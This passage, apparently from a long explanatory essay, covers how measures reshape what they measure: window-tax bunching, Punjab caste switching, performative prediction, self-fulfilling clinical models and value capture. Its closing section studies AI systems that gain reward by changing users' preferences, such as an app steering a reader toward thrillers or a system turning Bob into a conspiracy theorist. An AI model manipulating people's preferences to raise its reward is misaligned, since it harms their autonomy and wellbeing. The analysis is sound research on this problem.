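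But a mixture also spreads the risk, since one species may survive what kills the other. Science's *Forest Fight* describes an estate near Schwenda, in eastern Germany, with tall, neatly arranged spruces. A storm felled many of them in January 2018, and drought then weakened the rest, which let bark beetles spread. The owners could have learned little about this danger from average yields in calmer decades.

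The villagers who had used the old forests did not need research plots to notice the harm, because they lost grazing, food, firewood and medicinal plants when spruce replaced the old trees. This loss is much better established than the decline in timber, and the villagers would have suffered it even if every later crop of spruce had yielded as much timber as the tables predicted.

### Bunching under the window tax

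English tax officials didn't have to wait eighty years for evidence of their problem, because it was already in their ledgers. England introduced a window tax in 1696, about a century before France taxed windows and doors. People had greatly resented officials entering their homes to collect an earlier tax on hearths, but officials could count windows from outside. Parliament intended the number of windows to indicate a house's value, and so its occupants' wealth.

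Under the window tax rates set in 1747, a household with nine or fewer windows paid nothing. A household with 10 to 14 paid 6 pence for every window, one with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and one with 20 or more paid a shilling (12 pence). Adding a tenth window therefore cost 60 pence a year, more than 1% of an average annual income, because the household then had to pay for the other nine as well.

For *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) collected local tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. They looked for an unusual number of houses just below each tax threshold.

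| Most windows allowed at the lower rate | Houses with one fewer | Houses with exactly this number | Houses with one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 14 | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 19 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

Altogether, 43% of the houses had 9, 14 or 19 windows. It is hard to explain this without the tax.

Window counts also changed when Parliament moved the tax thresholds. In 1761 it began to tax houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different parts of England, so local building styles might explain some of the difference. But the historian M. Dorothy George, quoted by Oates and Schwab, says the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven windows fell by nearly two-thirds when Parliament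 extended the tax to them in 1766.

Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but not whether they changed what was being measured or only the record. Oates and Schwab mention a French example in which the army's minimum height was 1.57 metres. The records contain too many men just below that height and too few just above it, although men can't make themselves shorter. Householders, however, could brick up a window. They could also board it up until the collector had gone, but from 1747 the fine for reopening a window without notice was 20 shillings, many times the tax on it. The Ludlow figures therefore probably reflect real houses fairly well.

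If an official had recounted the windows in Ludlow, he would have found the ledger accurate. A nine-window house might have belonged to a family that needed nine windows or to a richer one that had bricked up three, and the tax office would have treated them alike. The ledger also left out the value of the lost daylight. Oates and Schwab estimated that value by simulating 1,000 households, adjusted to resemble the real data. In the simulation, the tax reduced the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1. For every £100 the government collected, households lost about another £13 in the value of the windows they gave up. This rough figure doesn't include illness.

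Many people pointed out the window tax's faults. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500. In 1781 a doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle to a house where six poor families lived with nearly every window blocked. His diagnosis may be wrong, but medical officers were still asking Parliament to abolish the tax on health grounds in 1846.

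Parliament repealed the window tax in 1851, after the mismatch had been public knowledge for generations. Oates and Schwab suggest that the tax lasted so long partly because governments badly needed money, especially for wars. The mismatch went uncorrected because the people who ran the tax could safely ignore it and many of those living in the darkest houses had no vote.

### Caste and land in Punjab

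In Punjab, people changed how officials recorded them rather than changing their houses. By the end of the nineteenth century, many farmers in this province of British India were losing land to moneylenders. The government feared a revolt, particularly because it recruited much of its army from landowning castes there. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act, passed in 1900 and in force from June 1901, listed certain castes as agricultural. Their members could sell or mortgage land only to other members of agricultural castes. The government soon used the same list to decide who could receive land in its new canal colonies, where irrigation had turned millions of acres of desert into farmland.

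Caste was thus a proxy for being a farmer who needed protection. Anyone outside the listed castes who wanted land had a strong reason to get onto the list. Some castes petitioned to have their official designation changed, and some individuals claimed to belong to another caste. Officials were already complaining in a report for 1904–05 that people of low caste who had made money were trying to register as agricultural so they could buy land.

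These reports show that people were switching, but not how many. *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (Cassan 2015) estimates the number from the colonial census. An earlier version (Cassan 2013) describes how he matched 86 groups of castes across the censuses from 1881 to 1921, although their names and classifications kept changing. The agricultural castes had grown more slowly than the others before 1901, so he tested whether the difference in growth rates changed after the law instead of simply comparing the castes' sizes.

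Suppose that in the decade before the law, the agricultural castes grew by 5% and the others by 7%, a difference of −2 percentage points. In the decade after the law, the agricultural castes grew by 7% and the others by 1%, a difference of +6. The difference changed by 8 points, which is about what Cassan found for each decade. If the two groups are roughly equal in size, as they were in Punjab, about four in every hundred people outside the agricultural castes would have to switch groups to produce that change. Each switch counts twice because it makes one group smaller and the other larger.

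Plague, malaria and influenza killed millions of people in these years, possibly more in some castes than in others. Cassan therefore compared British Punjab with the region's princely states, which had similar castes and the same epidemics, but where local rulers governed and the Act did not apply. The agricultural castes showed no comparable gain in the princely states, and the comparison raised the estimated effect in British Punjab to between 10 and 13 points. Migration could not account for the change, even if everyone who arrived had belonged to an agricultural caste and everyone who left had not.

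Cassan concluded that by 1921 about 656,000 people had switched caste, or 7.5% of those with a reason to do so. He estimated that they obtained between 3.9% and 8.2% of the land that the government distributed, so most of it still went to the castes on the government's list. These figures leave out another common evasion, in which a moneylender paid a member of an agricultural caste to hold land for him. No census could have revealed this, because neither man had to change caste.

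### Practical knowledge and working to rule

Evasion weakened the land law in Punjab, but people who don't follow official rules can also make a bad scheme look good. Some Russian peasants had consolidated their strips only on paper. An official who knew only the register could have taken their harvests as proof that consolidated farms survived droughts.

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that people gain through experience and can't easily reduce to rules. He argues that official plans always depend on it, although planners neither provide nor recognize it. He draws on Birgit Müller's research on East German factories, where informal fixers and traders kept production going by improvising repairs and bartering for supplies that had not arrived as planned. Managers could then report that their factories had met the plan.

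Anyone could credit an official success to some unseen informal practice, so this argument needs to be testable. The work-to-rule strike offers a test. Employees keep working but follow every regulation exactly and do nothing beyond their formal duties. Scott gives the example of workers at Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy equipment, who went back to the engineers' official procedures during a long dispute, knowing these would be slower and produce worse results than the methods they had developed themselves.

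Suppose a factory normally makes 100 engines a day, and its manager thinks the manual fully explains how. When the workers follow the manual exactly, they make 70. The other 30 depended on things the manual left out or got wrong, such as which checks could safely run at the same time.

The test probably exaggerates the contribution of *mētis*, because strikers want to cause trouble and may choose the most obstructive reading of a rule. Some of the checks they usually skip may also prevent rare accidents, in which case output falls because the work is being done more safely. But a large fall in output still shows that the written procedure could not have produced the earlier results by itself.

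Workers can run this test only while they still know a better way to work than the manual's. If the company replaces experienced staff with people who have learned only the manual, and lowers its target to 70 engines, a work-to-rule strike will not reduce output, because the manual will accurately describe how the factory already runs.

### Which evidence survives reshaping

Bunching is easy to recognize only while some people have not adapted. If every house built in Ludlow for a century had had nine windows, a visitor might have taken this for the local style. Oates and Schwab could compare houses at the thresholds with those on either side, and they knew when Parliament had changed the rates. A tax of 6 pence on every window, with no threshold, could also have darkened many houses without producing a spike at any number.

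A second record is useful only if people have not adjusted it to match the first. The officials who ran the Punjab census were separate from those who administered the land law, yet people who wanted land gave the census their new caste as well. Cassan could detect the change because the censuses of 1881 and 1891 came before the law. If Punjab had held its first census in 1911, it would have recorded the people who had switched as ordinary members of agricultural castes. Developers of predictive models face a similar problem when all their data were collected after the model began to influence the world.

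Once a measure reaches everywhere, as the law school rankings almost did, there are no unaffected places left to compare against. Cassan could use the princely states for comparison, though even there someone living near the border might have claimed a new caste to buy land on the British side. German foresters had mixed plots to compare against because research stations deliberately maintained them.

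Complaints depend on people who know what they have lost and can make officials listen. In *The Origins of Identity Politics*, Lee (2015) studied the petitions that Indian castes sent to the colonial census authorities and found that groups of middling status petitioned most. Lee argues that the poorest groups lacked educated members to organize a campaign, while the richest had other ways to gain influence. Silence from the poorest is therefore weak evidence that a scheme suits them. Complaints may also fade with time, since villagers who have only known a spruce forest may not miss the grazing their grandparents had.

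Evasion can disappear for the same reason. As long as villagers poach firewood, a forest guard can see that they want something the official forest doesn't provide. If they move away or start heating with coal, the poaching stops, and the guard's records look as they would if the forest had begun to meet their needs.

Reshaping can delay physical failure but can't prevent it. Trees planted to match a table still need nutrients and water, and the 1987 crash broke the fit between option prices and the Black–Scholes formula even though traders had relied on the formula for years. But such failures may come long after the decisions that caused them, and they usually have several possible causes, as the dispute over Saxony's spruce shows. Some losses never lead to such a failure. If a village stops letting its poorer families gather leftover grain, the fields go on producing as before, and the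 only evidence of the loss may be those families' memories.

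## Predictive models that change their own data

When a predictive model starts making mistakes, its developers usually collect newer data and train it again. This simple form of continual correction works well if the model doesn't influence the new data, but often it does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the study of this problem in machine learning, gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts that the applicant is likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. If the applicant does default, the bank's next dataset will include a default that its model helped to cause.

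In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would react to the forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a candidate will get 40% of the vote plus a fifth of whatever share the newspapers forecast. A forecast of 45% would lead to a result of 49%, but a forecast of 50% would come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a forecast that comes true always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, though that doesn't make it a good forecast to publish.

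### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a model's influence with a distribution map, written D. For each model θ that someone might use, D(θ) is the data that the world would then produce. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every model. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, then a model's performative risk is its error on the data that its own use produces:

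$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A performatively stable model only has to be the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. In an example from the 2020 paper, a model forecasts biased coins whose bias depends on the forecast. Half the coins are red and half are blue. Without a forecast, red coins land heads 60% of the time and blue coins 40%. If the forecast for a coin is above or below 50%, the coin's chance of heads moves in the same direction by 0.3 of the difference. The forecasts for red and blue must be equally far from 50%.

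| | Forecast for red coins | Red coins landing heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal model | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but its average error is lower because the forecasts push the coins further from an even chance, which makes them easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two ways of reducing error, learning and steering, with a simple identity. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then:

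$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

The first term is the replacement model's error on today's data, and learning reduces it. The bracket is the change in error from shifting the data, which is steering. Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one gives a first term of 0.2411 and a bracket of −0.0161, for a total error of 0.2250. But an analyst who has only today's data can calculate only the first term. Since 0.2411 is higher than the current error of 0.2296, she will keep the stable model.

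The usual way to refute a model is to show that another model fits the data better. Nobody can do this to a stable model with the data it produces, because by definition no other model fits those data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that checking whether a model is stable takes only that model's data, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

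Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a stable model can pass every possible comparison of its forecasts with the outcomes while explaining none of the variation between people and having the highest possible performative risk. For example, suppose teachers respond to forecasts so strongly that a student's chance of graduating always equals the forecast. If the model gives every student a 50% chance, half of them graduate. The forecasts are right on average for any group of students, but they don't help distinguish one student from another.

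If the model instead gave every student a 100% chance of graduating, they would all graduate and its error would be zero. Its error would also be zero if it gave every student a 0% chance and none of them graduated. These two models are equally good by performative risk, so even an optimal model is only as good as the measure of error its developers chose.

### Where retraining leads

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

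$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{b}$$

Here ε is how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model for a fixed set of data, and b is how much a shift in the data can change the slope of that curve. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εb/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

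The 2020 paper also shows that, under similar conditions, there is a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) found that this limit can be too large to be informative, and that retraining can converge to the worst model available. The paper's example is purely algebraic, but a bus company whose data followed the same equations would fail in a familiar way.

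The company runs n buses an hour at a cost of n²/2. Frequent buses attract more passengers, so each bus earns 0.8n. With five buses, each earns 4, and the company makes a profit of 20 − 12.5 = 7.5. The manager assumes that each bus will go on earning 4 and calculates that four buses would make 16 − 8 = 8. She cuts one bus, some passengers stop riding, each remaining bus earns 3.2, and profit falls to 12.8 − 8 = 4.8. If she repeats the calculation with the new data, the most profitable service appears to be an average of 3.2 buses an hour.

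Judged by the latest data, each cut looks like an improvement, but it reduces the company's profit. The convergence condition holds because ε is 0.8 and γ and b are both 1, so the process converges, in this case to no buses. Adding a bus at the start would have raised profit from 7.5 to 10.8. To discover this, the manager would have to estimate how passengers respond to the timetable before choosing one. Miller and colleagues recommend roughly this method instead of simple retraining.

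The convergence condition often fails in practice. Some schools give extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to a student near the cutoff. In an extreme case from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption that predictions have only a weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice".

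When a model's influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. But Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that developers can always get a stable mixture of models, however people respond. The developers run a standard learning algorithm, keep each version of the model it produces, and choose one at random for each prediction. In the alternating case, if each retraining uses all the past data instead of only the latest, most versions end up forecasting close to one half.

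This is useful to developers, who no longer have to keep adjusting for their own model's effects. It also means that models can stabilize under far more conditions than the early theory suggested, so stability is weak evidence that a model is good.

### A reversed ranking

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a feedback loop simple enough to work out by hand. A video platform predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and gives more prominent places to videos with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. If f is the prediction, then:

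$$\text{outcome} = s + \beta f$$

Here s is the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback. Each time the platform retrains the model, it uses the latest watch time as its new prediction. If β is between −1 and 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − β).

In an example with two videos, watch time is measured in hours. Video A has s = 0.3 and β = 0.5. Video B has s = 0.2 and β = 0.8, perhaps because its striking thumbnail works best at the top of a page. Both predictions start at zero.

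| Retraining | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.581 | 0.672 |
| Settled | 0.600 | 1.000 |

B overtakes A at the fourth retraining and stays ahead. Eventually visitors watch A for 0.6 hours and B for a full hour, exactly as the platform predicts. The predictions are correct about how long people watch, but without the platform's help people would watch A for longer than B. No comparison of predictions with watch times will show this. B's hour of viewing is real, as was the replanted forest's yield of 900 cubic metres.

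The reversal happens because the feedback is stronger for B than for A. If β were 0.8 for both, A would settle at 1.5 and B at 1.0, in the same order and the same 3:2 ratio as their values of s. Hardt calls s a stable signal and proves that retraining can find it even when the feedback is very strong. With β = 3, the predictions for A would grow without limit, from 0.3 to 1.2 to 3.9 and so on. Hardt prevents this with regularization, in this case a penalty δ on large predictions. Each new prediction is then (s + βf)/(1 + δ), and it settles at

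$$\frac{s}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

as long as β, ignoring its sign, is smaller than 1 + δ. With δ = 6, A settles at 0.075 and B at 0.05. These numbers are useless as estimates of watch time, but their ratio is still 3:2.

A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet repeated retraining still eventually settles on quality. Hardt's formula guarantees that the deviation from the true direction shrinks by about a tenth with each retraining here, so removing nine-tenths of it could take 22 retrainings.

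Regularization can also help when the feedback is uneven. With δ = 1, A settles at 0.2 and B at about 0.167, which puts them in the right order, as would any penalty above 0.4. But the predictions are only half the actual watch times, so a developer who judged the model by its accuracy would want to remove the penalty, and B would return to the top. Without knowing β for each video, nobody could say how large the penalty should be.

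Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. Developers often keep their old data as well, which makes the gap close far more slowly. If they add the same mixture to a growing pool each round, closing nine-tenths of the gap would take about ten billion rounds by Hardt's formula. In either case, the fresh text has to come from people whose writing the models haven't influenced.

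### Measuring the feedback

Hardt points out that developers can calculate β, the strength of the feedback, and s after only two updates, without waiting for the model to settle. The first three predictions for B were 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, so they rose by 0.16 and then by 0.128. Dividing the second rise by the first gives β = 0.128/0.16 = 0.8. The second prediction then gives s = 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2.

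The calculation is impossible once the model has settled, because the predictions are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, both differences are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. A prediction of 1 with an outcome of 1 fits s = 0.2 and β = 0.8, but it also fits s = 1 and β = 0, which would describe a video that people watch for an hour wherever it appears. A developer who has deleted the early versions can't tell these two cases apart.

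The platform could recover the evidence by randomizing some of the model's predictions. It could show B to some randomly chosen visitors as if its prediction were 0.5. They would watch for 0.6 hours instead of 1, and dividing that fall of 0.4 by the cut of 0.5 in the prediction again gives β = 0.8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that randomizing predictions and recording them lets researchers separate a model's effect from everything else. Researchers may be unable to do this if the predictions vary smoothly and follow a fixed rule, because similar cases then always get similar predictions, which leaves little to compare.

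Although cutoffs complicate the convergence proofs, they make it easier to tell whether extra help for students affects graduation rates. Students just above and just below a school's cutoff are much alike, but only those below it get the help. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the help is the likely reason. Farina and Perdomo cite research that found such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools.

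The strength of the feedback also depends on who makes the predictions. A traffic app with a few hundred users can't cause a jam. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for the average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model they describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two firms offering interchangeable services have none and can only learn what people do, not influence it.

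Hardt's calculation assumes that outcomes respond linearly to predictions, although Hardt extends the theory to some nonlinear responses. The platform needs enough viewers for random variation to average out, and it has to keep showing every kind of video, since it gets no data on a kind that nobody sees. Both s and β must also stay constant. If B's s rose from 0.2 to 0.232 just before the third retraining, the predictions would be 0.2, 0.36 and 0.52, and the same calculation would put β at 1 instead of 0.8. A video's s would also change if watching the video changed people's tastes.

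The hopeful result also assumes that s is what people care about, but the mathematics requires only that s doesn't depend on the prediction. A misleading title might keep people watching for just as long at the bottom of the page as at the top, and retraining would then estimate very accurately how long misleading titles keep people watching. The stable signal is still a proxy for what people care about, and finding it removes only the divergence that the model caused.

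### Clinical predictions that come true

A model that predicts something that matters in itself, such as survival, can still do harm while appearing to work. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only patients with good forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

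Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but doubles survival for fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only good forecasts treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last row is the standard measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The twenty additional deaths raised the model's score by widening the difference between the two groups.

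The reverse can happen too. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors give them an effective drug, and only 15 of them have heart attacks. The model's score drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that watched only this score might withdraw the model, even though using it had prevented 15 heart attacks.

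A different check, calibration, would catch both changes by comparing the forecast probability with how often the outcome occurs. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. They also note that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

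Even if a hospital checks calibration, the warning may not last, because the usual response to a badly calibrated model is to retrain it. The new model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, the hospital continues to leave them untreated, and 20% survive. The model is now stable, discriminates well and is well calibrated, and the hospital has no recent records of such patients receiving radiotherapy.

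*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model recommends against ECMO for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some with severe lung failure who have had stem-cell transplants. Without the machine, even fewer of them may survive. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, doctors would not find out, because none of the patients would be receiving it.

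Doctors can lose information even when a forecast does no harm. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die, the patient may die no sooner than they would have from the illness. The records will show a correct forecast whether or not the withdrawal changed the outcome, so nobody can learn from them which forecasts were wrong.

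It is unclear how often any of this happens in real hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues rely on proofs and simulations of a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. But doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, partly to spare patients with poor forecasts a treatment expected to be futile. American and European regulators recommend monitoring medical AI after its release, but their guidance focuses on how well the AI predicts.

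Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend counting what happens to patients instead. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital adopts a model is a start, but other treatments may have changed in the meantime. A better test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. In the cancer example, this would reveal the 20 extra deaths however accurate the model was. The test is easiest to run before the model is in general use, because afterwards someone has to persuade some doctors to give it up.

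## When people's aims adapt to the measure

A hospital that doubts its cancer model can check it by counting deaths, because patients want to live whatever the model predicts. Many other measures represent aims that change more easily. If a measure changes what people want, those who would once have complained about it may come to like it, and continual correction then loses the people most likely to notice a problem.

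In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for a desire that has shifted to fit what is available. The philosopher Richard Holton points out in a preface to the 2016 edition that the fable doesn't quite illustrate this, because the fox is also wrong about the grapes. A fox that simply stopped wanting grapes would make no mistake and would have what it wanted.

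Elster thought adaptive desires were a serious problem for theories that judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's desires. If desires adapt without limit, every policy satisfies them, so these theories can't help anyone choose between policies. They also imply that the fox who decides the grapes are sour loses nothing by going without them, even though he would have been better off eating them.

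People sometimes adjust their desires on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. Elster called this character planning and did not object to it. The fox's desires, by contrast, change "behind his back". But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that unconscious change can't be what is wrong with adaptive preferences, since hardly anyone deliberately cultivates hunger or sleepiness. Approving of one's desires on reflection also isn't enough to make them one's own. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife raised to be obedient dislikes washing the dishes and wishes she didn't mind. Colburn argues instead that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them.

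### Value capture

Measures can also change people's aims openly and with their consent. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

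Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still developing them. Their surroundings offer a simpler version of those values, usually a number. That version then comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to their own circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes much the same definition from an interview Nguyen gave when his book *The Score* came out that year.

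Using a number isn't enough for capture, since someone might count steps for a few months and then drop the count if it isn't making her feel better. Responding to incentives isn't enough either, since a law school dean may chase a higher ranking only because donors and applicants care about it. Nguyen thinks prospective students are a clearer case, because Espeland and Sauder found that most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly. This is hard to establish from behaviour, since employers also care where a lawyer studied. A better example may be the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators warned that it was a gross oversimplification, and a high rank brought no concrete reward, but governments became very keen to climb it.

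### Is the divergence hidden or gone?

Suppose Nadia reads long novels and argues about them with a friend on Sundays. In January she installs an app to help her get more out of reading. The app chooses her books and scores her by how many she finishes. Its developers know that she could finish more books and get less out of them, so every week they also ask her to rate her satisfaction from 0 to 10.

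At first Nadia rates a week with a long novel 6 and a week of short thrillers 3. The app recommends thrillers anyway, because she finishes more of them. After three weeks her tastes have changed, and she rates thrillers 9 and long novels 2. By December she has stopped seeing her friend, who reads too slowly for her. She answers every survey honestly, and the developers see her score and her satisfaction rise.

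The survey was meant to be an independent check on the score, but the app has influenced the answers. Whether the survey has missed anything depends on how much Nadia has changed. For a while she might still tell people that she reads to understand novels, while judging each week by the number of books she finished. Nguyen calls this application capture. People still describe their aims in terms of the old value, but they judge success by the metric. This hides the gap between the score and Nadia's stated aim, though a friend could expose it by asking her what she understood.

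Wholesale capture reshapes Nadia's purpose itself, and her description of it changes too. If she now says that she reads to finish books, and means it, the score measures what she wants, though it still doesn't measure what she wanted in January.

### Three standards for judging the change

The year went badly by the standard of what Nadia wanted in January. She installed the app to get more out of novels and now hardly reads them. The app didn't influence this standard, which is an advantage. But the poetry course her brother Omar took that year would also be a failure by the same standard. He rated detective stories 6 and poems 3 in January, but by December he rated detective stories 2 and poems 9. Education often changes what people want, and that is part of its purpose.

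One reply is that Omar wanted his tastes to develop and Nadia didn't, so we can still tell them apart by the aims they had in January. This works only for people who had formed such a wish. Value capture can also happen to someone whose values are still forming. A student who adopts the law school rankings before working out what she wants from a legal education has no settled earlier aims to consult.

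If December's aims are the standard, both of them had a good year. This standard seems respectful because it lets Nadia judge her own life, and later judgements often draw on more experience. But it has the problem Elster identified. An app that could teach people to enjoy anything would pass this test whatever it gave them, so passing is weak evidence that the app is good for them.

Someone could instead ask how Nadia is doing regardless of what she wants, by checking whether she can still follow a difficult book, has friends, and sleeps enough. The capability approach in ethics works roughly this way, looking at what people are able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that people can feel better about their lives than their objective circumstances warrant, which is a good reason to look beyond satisfaction. The capability approach might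 favour Omar, who can now read poems he couldn't before, over Nadia, who has lost a friend.

But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and many people live well without difficult novels. A public authority that used one list for everybody would also need items that officials could record and compare. The list would soon become another state simplification, which could diverge in the same way as the app's score.

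Nguyen looks at how people form their aims, which lets him avoid choosing between earlier and later ones. He took up rock climbing with the usual goal of managing harder climbs, and it made him miserable, but he flourished when he looked for elegant climbs instead. A friend taught him to love jazz, but he suspects she would have been disappointed if his taste had still matched hers ten years later. A good teacher leaves room for this kind of adjustment, but nobody can adjust how a Fitbit counts steps. So Omar's course might pass Nguyen's test, while Nadia's app might fail it even if she agreed to everything the app did. Colburn's test could give a different result for Nadia, because an influence she fully understood would not be covert.

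However, Nguyen's argument has a weak point. People adjust their values in response to feelings such as boredom and dread, but he accepts that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted, and Nadia isn't bored. Unadjusted values may generally suit people less well, but this doesn't show that Nadia's suit her badly.

Any of these standards would be hard to defend alone, but the developers could at least keep Nadia's January answers and compare them with her later ones. The Punjab censuses taken before the land law similarly made it possible to detect later changes of caste. Nadia's old answers show that her tastes changed, which gives someone a reason to ask how, but they can't settle whether her new tastes are better or worse.

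### Reward functions that change

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each action a system might take, and the system learns to get the highest total score. Developers usually assume that one fixed reward function can represent a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state" (which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions), and the system's actions can change that state.

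The developers must then decide which version of the person should judge each action. If the person judges it at the time, the system maximizes

$$R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1)+R_{\theta_2}(s_2,a_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_H}(s_H,a_H)$$

Here θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t, a_t is the system's action, s_t is the state of the rest of the world, and R is the resulting reward. H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead the system takes into account. Replacing θ_t with the person's initial state gives the earlier-aims standard, and replacing it with their final state gives the later-aims standard.

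The totals for Nadia over 52 weeks depend on this choice. Her tastes change only if the app gives her thrillers.

| Nadia's aims used to judge each week | Long novels all year | Thrillers all year |
|---|---|---|
| Her aims in January | 312 | 156 |
| Her aims that week | 312 | 450 |
| Her aims at the end of the year | 312 | 468 |

An app that maximizes either of the last two totals will choose thrillers, even if it has no goal concerning Nadia's tastes. Long novels score 6 a week for as long as she prefers them. Thrillers score poorly for three weeks, but then her tastes change and she gives 9 every week to books that are easy to supply. If she judges each week at the time, the two choices tie at 36 after six weeks, and thrillers are ahead from then on.

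Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case in which a person has two states and can't return to the original one. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will do best by changing the person. For Nadia, the average is 9 after the change and 6 without it.

A strong initial objection may only delay this. In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If leaving him alone earns 10 a step, influencing him earns less over two steps (0 versus 20) but more over three (100 versus 30).

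If Bob hated the prospect enough, perhaps his first rating should have been much lower. But if he may exaggerate before the change to prevent it, he may also exaggerate afterwards to justify it, with nothing to limit how far he goes either time. Adding the ratings together also assumes that a 9 from Nadia in December means as much as a 9 from her would have meant in January, which philosophers dispute.

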